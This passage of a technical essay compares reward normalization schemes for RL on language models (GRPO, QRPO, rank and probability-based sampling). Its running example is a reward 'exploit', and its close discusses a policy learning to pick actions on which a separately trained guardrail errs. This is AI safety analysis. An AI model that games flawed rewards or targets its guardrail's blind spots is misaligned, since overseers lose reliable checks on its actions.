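The standard deviation is at least easier to estimate than the range. The exploit accounts for only 7.5% of the variance, so a large sample that misses it still gives nearly the right standard deviation. But such a sample doesn't reveal that an option so far from the mean exists.

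### Group normalization in GRPO

The most common use of spread normalization in AI is in GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question, often eight, and computes an advantage for each:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. FlowRL normalizes its rewards with the same formula before applying β.

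Small groups limit the outlier problem. In a group of eight, no advantage can exceed √7, or about 2.65. A good plan among seven ordinary ones gets exactly this advantage, and so would the exploit in its place. The exploit's extra reward has no effect unless a good plan is in the same group.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen et al., 2025) criticizes dividing by the standard deviation because its size depends on how hard the question is. When a grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the rewards vary little on questions that the model nearly always or nearly never solves. Dividing by a small standard deviation gives those questions extra weight. The paper's alternative, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO Done Right"), subtracts the mean but doesn't divide.

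The size of the effect follows from an identity in Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. If k of G answers are correct, the group's standard deviation is

σ = √(k(G − k)) / G.

The training update is a term for the direction of the change, multiplied by σ in GRPO and by σ² in Dr. GRPO. With one correct answer out of eight, σ is 0.33, and with four it is 0.5. A question with one correct answer therefore gets 66% of the weight of a question with four in GRPO, but only 44% in Dr. GRPO. When the answers are all correct or all wrong, σ is zero and neither method learns anything from the group.

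With very large groups, GRPO in effect maximizes 2 arcsin(√p) instead of the success rate p, so raising the success rate from 5% to 6% counts about twice as much as raising it from 50% to 51%. Bay and Yearick applied their formulas to Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates. Dividing by the standard deviation raised the share of training weight on extreme problems from 13.9% to 24.7%. In groups of eight, 44% gave no training signal.

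It is less clear whether the extra weight does harm. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with both methods and found that Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong answers, but Dr. GRPO also removes a separate division by answer length, which probably explains most of that result. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to express how sure it is, and dropping only the division by the standard deviation raised the model's scores by 0.06 on average. However, in a simulation with 6,000 artificial problems, Bay and Yearick found that GRPO improved on the hardest problems where Dr. GRPO stalled, so a designer who cares most about hard problems might want to keep the extra weight.

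Neither version scores answers accurately on hard questions, according to *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026). If the model solves a question 5% of the time, most groups of eight contain no success and provide no training signal. Among the groups that contain at least one, the average success rate is about 15%, so a correct answer looks less exceptional than it is. Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of this error but doesn't remove it.

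Dividing by the group's standard deviation affects the temperature only when there is a KL penalty. Liu and colleagues train without one, so the ideal end point is a policy that maximizes reward, and the division only changes how much weight each question gets in training. With a penalty, halving a group's standard deviation doubles the effective β for that question. The standard deviation also changes as the model improves, so a fixed KL penalty doesn't keep the temperature fixed.

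### Rank: replacing reward by its quantile

Rank normalization replaces an option's reward with its quantile, the share of the base distribution that scores no higher. An answer that beats or ties 90% of the base model's answers gets 0.9. As with a quantilizer, applying a strictly increasing function to the reward doesn't change the result.

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, use quantiles to solve a technical problem in training exponential samplers. The ideal sampler π satisfies

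log(π(x)/μ(x)) = βR(x) − log Z,

where Z is the base distribution's average of exp(βR). If Z were known, a developer could compute the right-hand side for any answer and train the model to match it. But rare, very high rewards dominate the average. For normal rewards with a standard deviation of 1 and β = 10, most of Z comes from answers about 10 standard deviations above the mean, and Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a usable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

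Quantiles avoid this because, without ties, they are spread evenly between 0 and 1 whatever the reward or base model. Z is then exactly (e^β − 1)/β. The designer still has to estimate each answer's quantile, but Matrenok and colleagues managed with 1 to 20 reference answers per prompt. With a single reference answer, the estimated quantile is either 0 or 1. More references helped when the training answers came from the base model, but made little difference when the training answers came from a stronger model, because most of those scored higher than all the references.

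The method, QRPO, did well in the paper's experiments. On LeetCode programming problems, an 8-billion-parameter model's solutions passed 32.7% of test cases after QRPO, up from 20.9% before training. DPO, a popular method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers, reached 30.2%, and REBEL, which fits differences in raw reward, reached 26.1%. In chat, QRPO did better than the alternatives with a Llama model and about as well as the best of them with a Mistral model. The results show that rank-based training works, but they don't isolate the effect of ranking the rewards, because these methods differ in more than normalization.

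When β is applied to reward quantiles, its meaning carries over from one reward to another, as Matrenok and colleagues point out. Without ties, a sampler with β = 1 always beats a random base answer 58% of the time, with a KL divergence of 0.04 nats from the base. At β = 10 the figures are 90% and 1.3 nats. No answer can become more than β/(1 − e^(−β)) times as likely as under the base, which is 1.6 times at β = 1 and 10 times at β = 10. Like a quantilizer's limit, this one holds however large an exploit's reward is.

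A formula in *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) shows that, without ties, best-of-n is the same as proportional sampling on the reward's quantile with an exponent of n − 1. For n = 2 the exponent is 1, so drawing two answers and keeping the better one samples answers in proportion to their rank.

### Ties, sampling error and a choice of curve

How ties are counted can matter a great deal. In the million-plan example, nearly all plans are ordinary, so an ordinary plan scores at least as high as 99.9% of plans. Its quantile is therefore 0.999, and the sampler barely distinguishes it from a good plan. Balashankar and colleagues instead count a tie as half a win, which gives ordinary plans a rank of 0.4995 and good plans 0.9995. At β = 1 this hardly changes the exploit's probability, but at β = 10 good plans rise from 0.1% of draws to 12.9%, and the exploit rises from 0.0001%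 to 0.013%. Under careful review, the average value is 1.13, higher than the 1.10 for the quantilizer at q = 0.01. However, the exploit is now 130 times as likely as under the base, which breaks the tenfold limit.

Balashankar and colleagues also bound the sampling error. With K base answers per prompt, there is a 95% chance that every estimated rank is within √(1.84/K) of the true one. They used K = 100, which gives a margin of 0.14. A margin of 0.01 would take about 18,000 answers per prompt. A sample of 100 also can't distinguish the top 1% from the top millionth, which weakens selection for both brilliant answers and rare exploits.

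One method trains models for use with best-of-n. It ranks each answer and then applies a function to the rank, such as e^(10 × rank), which emphasizes the top answers. When the best of four answers was kept, this raised the win rate against the original model by up to 3% for helpful dialogue and up to 8% for summaries, compared with the best earlier method. A larger language model judged the answers, and its judgments matched human preferences about 77% of the time. Ranking discards the original spacing between rewards, so the designer still has to choose a new spacing through the function applied to the rank.

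*Order-Preserving GFlowNets* learns the spacing between rewards during training. It trains the network on pairs of options, learning rewards that give the better option in each pair as large a share of the pair's total reward as possible. If the rewards must lie between 1/γ and 1, and each pair consists of neighbors in the ranking, each learned reward is the geometric mean of the ones just below and above it. With γ = 100, options A, B and C get 0.01, 0.1 and 1, whether their original rewards were 1, 2 and 3 or 1, 2 and 10. Sampling in proportion to these rewards is the same as sampling in proportion to exp(β × rank), with β = log γ when ranks run from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best.

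In practice, γ grows toward infinity during training, so the sampler approaches a maximizer. The reward's unit no longer matters, but the temperature now depends on how long training lasts. This suits a search for the best option, but offers little to someone who wants to keep drawing lower-reward options too. In a search for neural network designs, the method beat ordinary GFlowNets at every reward exponent tried, from 4 to 128, especially early on. Its reward was each design's accuracy after 12 rounds of training, and it still did well when designs were judged on their accuracy after 200.

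### When one option changes the odds between others

With all these methods, the odds between two options depend on what else is in the set. Deleting the exploit from the million plans raises the odds of a given good plan against a given ordinary one from 1.12 to 2.72 under range normalization at β = 1. Under spread normalization, the same deletion multiplies those odds by 3.4. Deleting one plan in a million hardly changes the ranks, but adding a million plans with reward 1.5 raises the odds under rank normalization from 1.001 to 1.65.

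In small groups, the effect can reverse the direction of training. In GRPO, a good plan among seven ordinary ones gets an advantage of 2.65. If the exploit replaces one of the ordinary plans, the group mean rises to 2.25 and the good plan's advantage falls to −0.08, so training makes the good plan slightly less likely.

The earlier proof about fixed weights implies that some dependence of this kind is unavoidable. It is a fault when the added option gives no information about the others, and especially when someone can add options on purpose. Suppose a system uses range normalization with β = 10, and an attacker adds a plan with reward 1,000. The system picks that plan only about 2% of the time, but adding it lowers the odds of a good plan against an ordinary one from 3.0 to 1.01, which nearly erases the system's preference for good plans.

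Normalizing by range, spread or rank also magnifies trivial differences. If a prompt has two equally common answers with rewards of 7.00 and 7.01, range normalization turns the rewards into 0 and 1, and at β = 10 the higher-scoring answer becomes about 22,000 times as likely as the other. If the difference is noise in the reward model, the sampler almost always picks the same answer because of that noise.

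The dependence is acceptable when the designer wants a relative score. "Better than 90% of the base model's answers" means the same for two graders even when they use different scales. A high rank doesn't mean that an answer is good, because the best of a hundred harmful answers also ranks at the top.

A designer can also avoid most of the problem by fixing the comparison set in advance. QRPO generates its reference answers before training and keeps them, whereas GRPO computes new statistics for every group. With a fixed reference set, each option has a fixed normalized reward, so adding or removing other options doesn't affect the odds. But if a later system finds a plan with reward 15, range normalization with the old limits of 1 and 10 gives it 1.56, which exceeds the assumed maximum of 1 and breaks the e^β guarantee. Rank normalization still gives the plan 1, the same as the exploit.

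## Reading the reward as a probability

After normalizing a reward, the designer must still choose how sharply the sampler responds to it. If the reward is the probability that an option succeeds, Bayes' rule implies that the sampler should choose options in proportion to their reward. The designer must still decide what counts as success, which can matter as much as the choice of temperature.

### Conditioning on success

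Suppose a system draws an option x from the base distribution μ and tries it, and the attempt succeeds with probability R(x). The probability of drawing x and succeeding is μ(x)R(x). Adding these products over all options gives p, the overall probability of success. Therefore

probability of x given success = μ(x)R(x) / p.

This is a true posterior. The hypothesis is "the system drew x", the data are "it succeeded", and R(x) is the likelihood, with an exponent of one as in any posterior. If three equally common options succeed 10%, 20% and 30% of the time, the overall success rate p is 20% and the posterior probabilities are again 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. A system can sample from this posterior without calculating it, by drawing and trying options until one succeeds. That takes 1/p attempts on average, or five in this example.

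When the reward is a probability of success, it has a natural zero and unit, because 0 means that an option never succeeds and 1 means that it always does. Adding 0.1 to every reward would misstate how often the options succeed, rather than express the same preferences differently. Squaring the rewards would also be a mistake, because an option's probabilities of success and failure must sum to one.

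If p is the average, under the base distribution, of the R the sampler uses, then no option becomes more than 1/p times as likely as it is under the base distribution, because R(x) can't exceed 1. The earlier bound on the probability of a set B of bad options under proportional sampling becomes μ(B)/p, and it holds even if the predictor is badly wrong about those options. The KL divergence from the base distribution is at most log(1/p).

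The divergence reaches that limit when every option either always succeeds or always fails. Conditioning on success then removes the options that fail and multiplies the probability of each remaining option by 1/p, so every remaining option has a log ratio of log(1/p). If 1% of base draws succeed, the divergence is 4.6 nats, and the sampler behaves like a quantilizer with q = 0.01, except that the success rate sets q. Protection is much weaker when the goal is ambitious. If only one base draw in a billion succeeds, the divergence can reach 20.7 nats, and the sampler can make an option a billion times as likely.

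This posterior gives the probability that the system tried each option, given that the attempt worked. The derivation doesn't show that an agent should act by sampling from it. An agent that cares only about success should pick the option with the highest R. In the three-option example, that agent succeeds 30% of the time, compared with 23% for sampling from the posterior and 20% for sampling from the base distribution. Sampling therefore needs some other justification, such as the 1/p limit.

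### The choice of event sets the sharpness

If we divide the rewards in the million-plan example by 10, we can read them as success probabilities of 10% for ordinary plans, 20% for good plans, and 100% for the exploit. The table conditions on four events, treating repeated attempts at a plan as independent.

| Event | Probability of the exploit |
|---|---|
| At least one success in ten attempts | 0.00015% |
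| Success in a single attempt | 0.001% |
| Five successes in five attempts | 8.8% |
| Ten successes in ten attempts | 99.98% |

Every row is a posterior at temperature one. A plan succeeds k times in a row with probability R^k, so requiring k successes has the same effect as a reward exponent of k. The designer still has to choose the exponent, but people can now discuss what it means. For example, a company can say whether it needs a plan to work once or ten times in a row.

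The calculation depends on what the 10% describes. Suppose one ordinary plan in ten is sound, and a sound plan works every time. Five attempts at the same plan then all succeed or all fail, so the probability of five successes is still 10%. If the same is true of the good plans, the exploit stays at 0.001% however many successes the designer requires. If a predictor gives only the chance of a single success, the designer can't tell from it whether repeated attempts would succeed independently.

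Success often means passing a threshold, and moving the threshold can change more than the sharpness of the sampling distribution. Suppose three plans have normally distributed profits, in millions of dollars.

| Plan | Mean | Standard deviation | Chance of profit above 2 | Chance of profit above 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 1 | 1 | 16% | 0.003% |
| Steady | 2 | 1 | 50% | 0.13% |
| Gamble | 0 | 3 | 25% | 4.8% |

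Raising the threshold from 2 to 5 increases the odds of the steady plan against the weak one from about 3:1 to 43:1. It also takes the gamble from half as likely as the steady plan to 35 times as likely. Changing the unit of a reward never reorders the options this way.

### Control as inference

Many researchers apply the same reasoning to rewards that aren't probabilities. Levine's *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) gives the standard version. Each step of a task gets an imaginary yes-or-no variable, "optimality", which is yes with probability exp(r), where r is the reward for that step. Conditioning on a yes at every step weights each course of events by its ordinary probability times exp(total reward). For a single choice, this gives exponential sampling at β = 1.

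The framework lets researchers plan actions with any probabilistic inference algorithm. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) adds that finding a policy from rewards and recovering rewards from behavior become two queries to the same model. But Levine concedes that the definition may look like "a peculiar and arbitrary choice", and it is arbitrary with respect to temperature.

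The definition works only if r is never positive, since exp(r) would otherwise exceed 1. Levine therefore subtracts the highest reward from every reward. *Optimization Algorithm for Feedback and Feedforward Policies towards Robot Control* (2021) builds this subtraction into the definition, giving the probability of optimality as exp((r − c)/τ), where c is the highest reward and τ is a tunable temperature. Subtracting c sets the zero point of the reward scale, and dividing by τ sets its unit. Levine points out that a temperature doesn't make the framework more general, because a designer can always multiply the rewards by a constant instead.

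In the million-plan example, subtracting 10 from the original rewards gives an ordinary plan a reward of −9 and a probability of optimality of about one in 8,100. Doubling that reward to −18 changes the probability to about one in 66 million. No experiment could show which figure is right, because "optimality" has no meaning apart from the formula, whereas a claim that a plan succeeds 10% of the time can be checked by trying the plan repeatedly.

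The arbitrary unit causes a further problem when chance affects the outcome. Suppose a safe action has a value of −2, and a risky one leads to 0 or −10 with equal probability. The risky action is worse on average, at −5. But its probability of optimality is the average of exp(0) and exp(−10), or about 0.5, while the safe action's is exp(−2), or about 0.14. Conditioning on optimality therefore favors the risky action by 3.7 to 1. Dividing all the values by ten changes the probabilities to 0.68 for the risky action and 0.82 for the safe one, so conditioning then favors the safe action.

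Levine calls this risk-seeking undesirable and corrects it by keeping the environment's own probabilities fixed during conditioning. An action's value then depends on the average value of what follows. With the original values, this makes the safe action about 20 times as likely as the risky one. The correction would be unnecessary if the reward gave a real probability of success. If the risky action really succeeded half the time and the safe one 14% of the time, an agent that wanted success would be right to prefer the risky one.

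Another approach, from theoretical neuroscience, writes the goal as a probability distribution. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that updating beliefs and choosing actions then both minimize quantities built from surprise, the negative logarithm of a probability. This fixes the unit, but the designer still has to choose how much probability the goal distribution gives the desired outcome. If there is only one alternative outcome, raising that probability from 90% to 99% raises the log-odds from 2.2 to 4.6, which has about the same effect as doubling a difference in reward.

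### The probability of being the best option

O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, object that the "posterior" from exp(reward) usually has little to do with how likely an action is to be the best. In their example, one action is known to give a reward of 1, another either always gives 2 or always gives −2, with equal probability, and the rest give slightly less than 1. The agent acts repeatedly, so it could learn everything it needs to know by trying the uncertain action once.

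The uncertain action has a 50% chance of being the best, but its expected reward is 0, so exponential sampling on expected reward rarely selects it. The table shows the probabilities for 100 actions when the inferior ones give a reward of 0.999. It also includes K-learning, the remedy O'Donoghue and colleagues propose.

| Rule | Action that pays 1 | Uncertain action | 98 inferior actions together |
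|---|---|---|---|
| Actual probability of being best | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Exponential sampling, β = 1 | 1.0% | 0.4% | 98.6% |
| Exponential sampling, β = 10 | 1.0% | 0.00005% | 99.0% |
| K-learning, β = 1 | 1.0% | 1.4% | 97.6% |
| K-learning, β = 10 | 0.009% | 99.1% | 0.9% |

K-learning averages exp(β × value) over the agent's beliefs, instead of averaging the value and then taking the exponential. At β = 1, the uncertain action gets a weight of (e² + e⁻²)/2, or 3.8, compared with 2.7 for the action that pays 1. For larger problems, the practical algorithm achieves a similar effect by adding a bonus for actions the agent has rarely tried.

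O'Donoghue and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with always choosing the best action. The ideal strategy tries the uncertain action immediately. Half the time the agent gets −2 instead of 1, a regret of 3, so the average regret is 1.5. K-learning's regret is at most 2.2 however many actions there are, while the regret of exponential sampling on expected reward grows at least in proportion to the number of actions. In a second test, an agent had to make a long series of correct moves to find the only reward in a grid. K-learning performed well on large grids, unlike exponential sampling.

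This is strong evidence against using exp(expected reward) to guide exploration, though O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can work extremely well when exploration isn't the difficulty. Their remedy, K-learning, also keeps the temperature. It comes with a schedule for β, but β still multiplies a reward, so the schedule has to change with the reward's unit. The table shows that K-learning's probabilities can also be far from the actual 50% and 50%.

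Its optimism would be dangerous where mistakes are serious. If the uncertain action's bad outcome had a reward of −2,000 instead of −2, the action's weight at β = 1 would fall only from 3.76 to 3.69.

Thompson sampling doesn't use a temperature. The agent draws one possible world from its beliefs and takes the action that is best in that world, so it chooses each action with the probability that the action is best. In the 100-action example, it tries the uncertain action half the time until it learns the answer, and its average regret is 2. Changing the reward's unit or zero point doesn't change its choices, because the best action in each possible world stays the same.

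The randomness in Thompson sampling comes entirely from the agent's uncertainty, so it fades as the agent learns. Suppose the agent estimates the rewards of two options as 10 and 9, with independent, normally distributed errors. If each error has a standard deviation of 5, Thompson sampling picks the first option 56% of the time. This rises to 76% when the standard deviation is 1 and to 99.8% when it is 0.25. An agent that knows the measured rewards of all million plans picks the exploit every time. Thompson sampling therefore offers no lasting protection against a flawed reward, and more data about that reward make the agent more likely to pick the exploit.

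The odds between two options can also shift when a third is added. Pitis gives an example in which a is worth 2 or 5 and b is worth 0 or 4, with all four combinations equally likely. Option a is better in three of the four, so its odds against b are 3 to 1. If a third option, c, is always worth 3, it is the best option when a is worth 2 and b is worth 0, a case in which a previously beat b. The odds of a against b then fall to 2 to 1, although the values of a and b have not changed.

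This doesn't happen with one kind of uncertainty. Pitis cites a 1977 result by Yellott about agents that add independent random noise to each option's value and choose the option with the highest total. With three or more options, the odds between two of them are unaffected by the others only if the noise has a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on one side, in which case the agent is an exponential sampler.

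β can then be read as a measure of how accurate the agent's reward estimates are. Gumbel noise that produces exponential sampling has a standard deviation of about 1.28/β, so β = 1 fits an agent whose estimates are typically off by about 1.28 units of reward. Doubling the rewards doubles the errors and halves β, which leaves the choices unchanged. But to set β this way, the designer must know how large the errors are, and real errors may be neither independent nor Gumbel-distributed.

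### What calibration has to show

A score between 0 and 1 isn't necessarily a probability. Dividing the million-plan rewards by 10 put them in the right range, but only a record of successes and failures could show that ordinary plans succeed 10% of the time. A predictor is calibrated if about 20% of the options it scores at 20% succeed, and likewise for every other score. Trying 400 of the options scored at 20% would measure their success rate with a standard error of 2 percentage points.

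Poor calibration can reintroduce an unwanted exponent. Suppose one option succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and an overconfident predictor doubles the log-odds of both, giving 98.8% and 1.2%. If the options are equally common under the base, a sampler that uses these outputs picks the better option 81 times as often as the other, instead of 9 times, just as if the true probabilities had been squared. A predictor that outputs half the true value of every probability is also badly calibrated, but it doesn't affect the sampler because the factor cancels.

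Calibration alone doesn't determine the sampler. A predictor that gives every plan the average success rate is perfectly calibrated over draws from the base, but conditioning on its predictions returns the base distribution. A calibrated predictor that distinguishes good plans from bad ones produces a sharper sampler, so the sharpness depends partly on how well it makes that distinction.

Rare, high-scoring options are the hardest to check. Suppose the predictor is right about the ordinary and good plans, but it gives the exploit a 100% chance of success when the exploit always fails by the standard people care about. The table compares the predicted average success rate with the true one.

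| Sampler | Exploit | Reported success rate | True success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 0.0001% | 10.01% | 10.01% |
| Conditioned on one success | 0.001% | 10.02% | 10.02% |
| Conditioned on five successes | 8.8% | 18.2% | 9.4% |
| Conditioned on ten successes | 99.98% | 99.98% | 0.003% |

A test on 100,000 base draws would have a 10% chance of including the exploit, and the predictor would look excellent. Fifty draws from the sampler conditioned on five successes would have a 99% chance of including it. The designer therefore has to check calibration on the options that the final sampler picks, ideally by reviewing or simulating them before anyone carries them out. If the designer changes the event, they have to repeat the check, because the sampler will pick different options.

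The person or program that records success must also be harder to fool than the reward. If the exploit fools that person or program too, it will count as a success every time, and the predictor will appear perfectly calibrated. Calibration data only measure how well the predictor forecasts the recorded event, so they can't show whether that event was the right one to predict.

The Scientist AI Predictor may be highly confident on a query when the Bayesian posterior is not. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues argue that the probability of encountering such a query falls toward zero with enough computation. This is reassuring for ordinary questions, but less so when a system searches through many possible actions for the highest score, because the search can find the rare exceptions.

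### A policy built from an honest predictor

Bengio proposes building an agent from the Predictor. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he suggested asking the Predictor for the probability that an action will achieve both a user's goal and a safety goal. He said these probabilities are enough to produce a policy, a rule for choosing actions.

He did not specify the rule. At one point he spoke of learning "good conditional probabilities of what actions to do" to achieve the goals, which sounds like conditioning on success. Shortly afterward he spoke of asking which action would "maximise the probability" of a goal. Conditioning on success and maximising its probability are very different policies, as an example with two actions shows.

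Suppose the cautious action makes up 90% of the base distribution, achieves the goal 30% of the time and causes harm 0.1% of the time. The bold action makes up the other 10%, achieves the goal 90% of the time and causes harm 20% of the time. If harm is independent of achieving the goal, the probability of achieving the goal without causing harm is about 30% for the cautious action and 72% for the bold one.

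| Rule | Bold action chosen | Probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| Base distribution | 10% | 2.1% |
| Condition on both goals | 21% | 4.3% |
| Maximize the probability of both goals | 100% | 20% |
| Condition on the user's goal once and no harm in 100 uses | almost never | 0.1% |

Including safety in the event doesn't by itself make the policy safe, because a better chance of achieving the user's goal can outweigh a higher risk of harm. The rule in the last row avoids this by requiring a much longer record of safety than of success. Under any of these rules, a guardrail that rejects actions with more than a 1% chance of harm would also exclude the bold action.

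Bengio's main concern in the interview was over-optimization. If developers train a policy separately from its guardrail and the policy is much more capable, it could learn to propose actions on which the guardrail makes mistakes, much as jailbreaks exploit mistakes in today's models. He said neural networks will always make some mistakes, and he called a fully adversarial contest between the policy and the guardrail hopeless.

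Bengio offered two answers. First, the Predictor could estimate a confidence interval around each probability, so that the system can reject questions when its answer is too uncertain. Second, the policy and the guardrail could use the same network and be trained together, so that the policy isn't over-optimized where the guardrail is uncertain. Both are sensible, but a confidence interval is another prediction and may be wrong on the same unusual actions. Bengio said his mathematical guarantees don't depend on it.

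The rule for choosing actions affects how much over-optimization there is to prevent. Suppose 1,000 equally common actions each have a 50% chance of meeting both goals, and the predictor's errors have a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A maximizer picks the action with the highest score, which will typically appear to have a 66% chance. Proportional sampling picks actions that appear to have a 50.5% chance on average, and requiring ten successes raises this only to about 55%. If the predictor underestimates the harm of some actions, a maximizer will tend to pick those actions, while a proportional sampler will hardly favor them.

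As of early December 2026, LawZero did not appear to have published a specification for agents built on the Predictor. The July paper by Bengio and colleagues leaves the safety of such agents out of scope and lists it as future work. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* places any agency in explicit code that people can audit, but says there is more to explain about its role. *AI Safety* (September 2026) describes a separate program that might propose an action, such as deploying a software patch, while the Predictor forecasts the consequences.

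The July paper requires every choice made outside the Predictor to follow explicit, audited criteria, so a future rule would have to state in writing any exponent, threshold or decision to maximize. Bengio and colleagues also note that an agent can't always stay safe by withholding an answer, since doing nothing may be harmful. The agent therefore needs a conservative default action for when the proposed action looks riskier.
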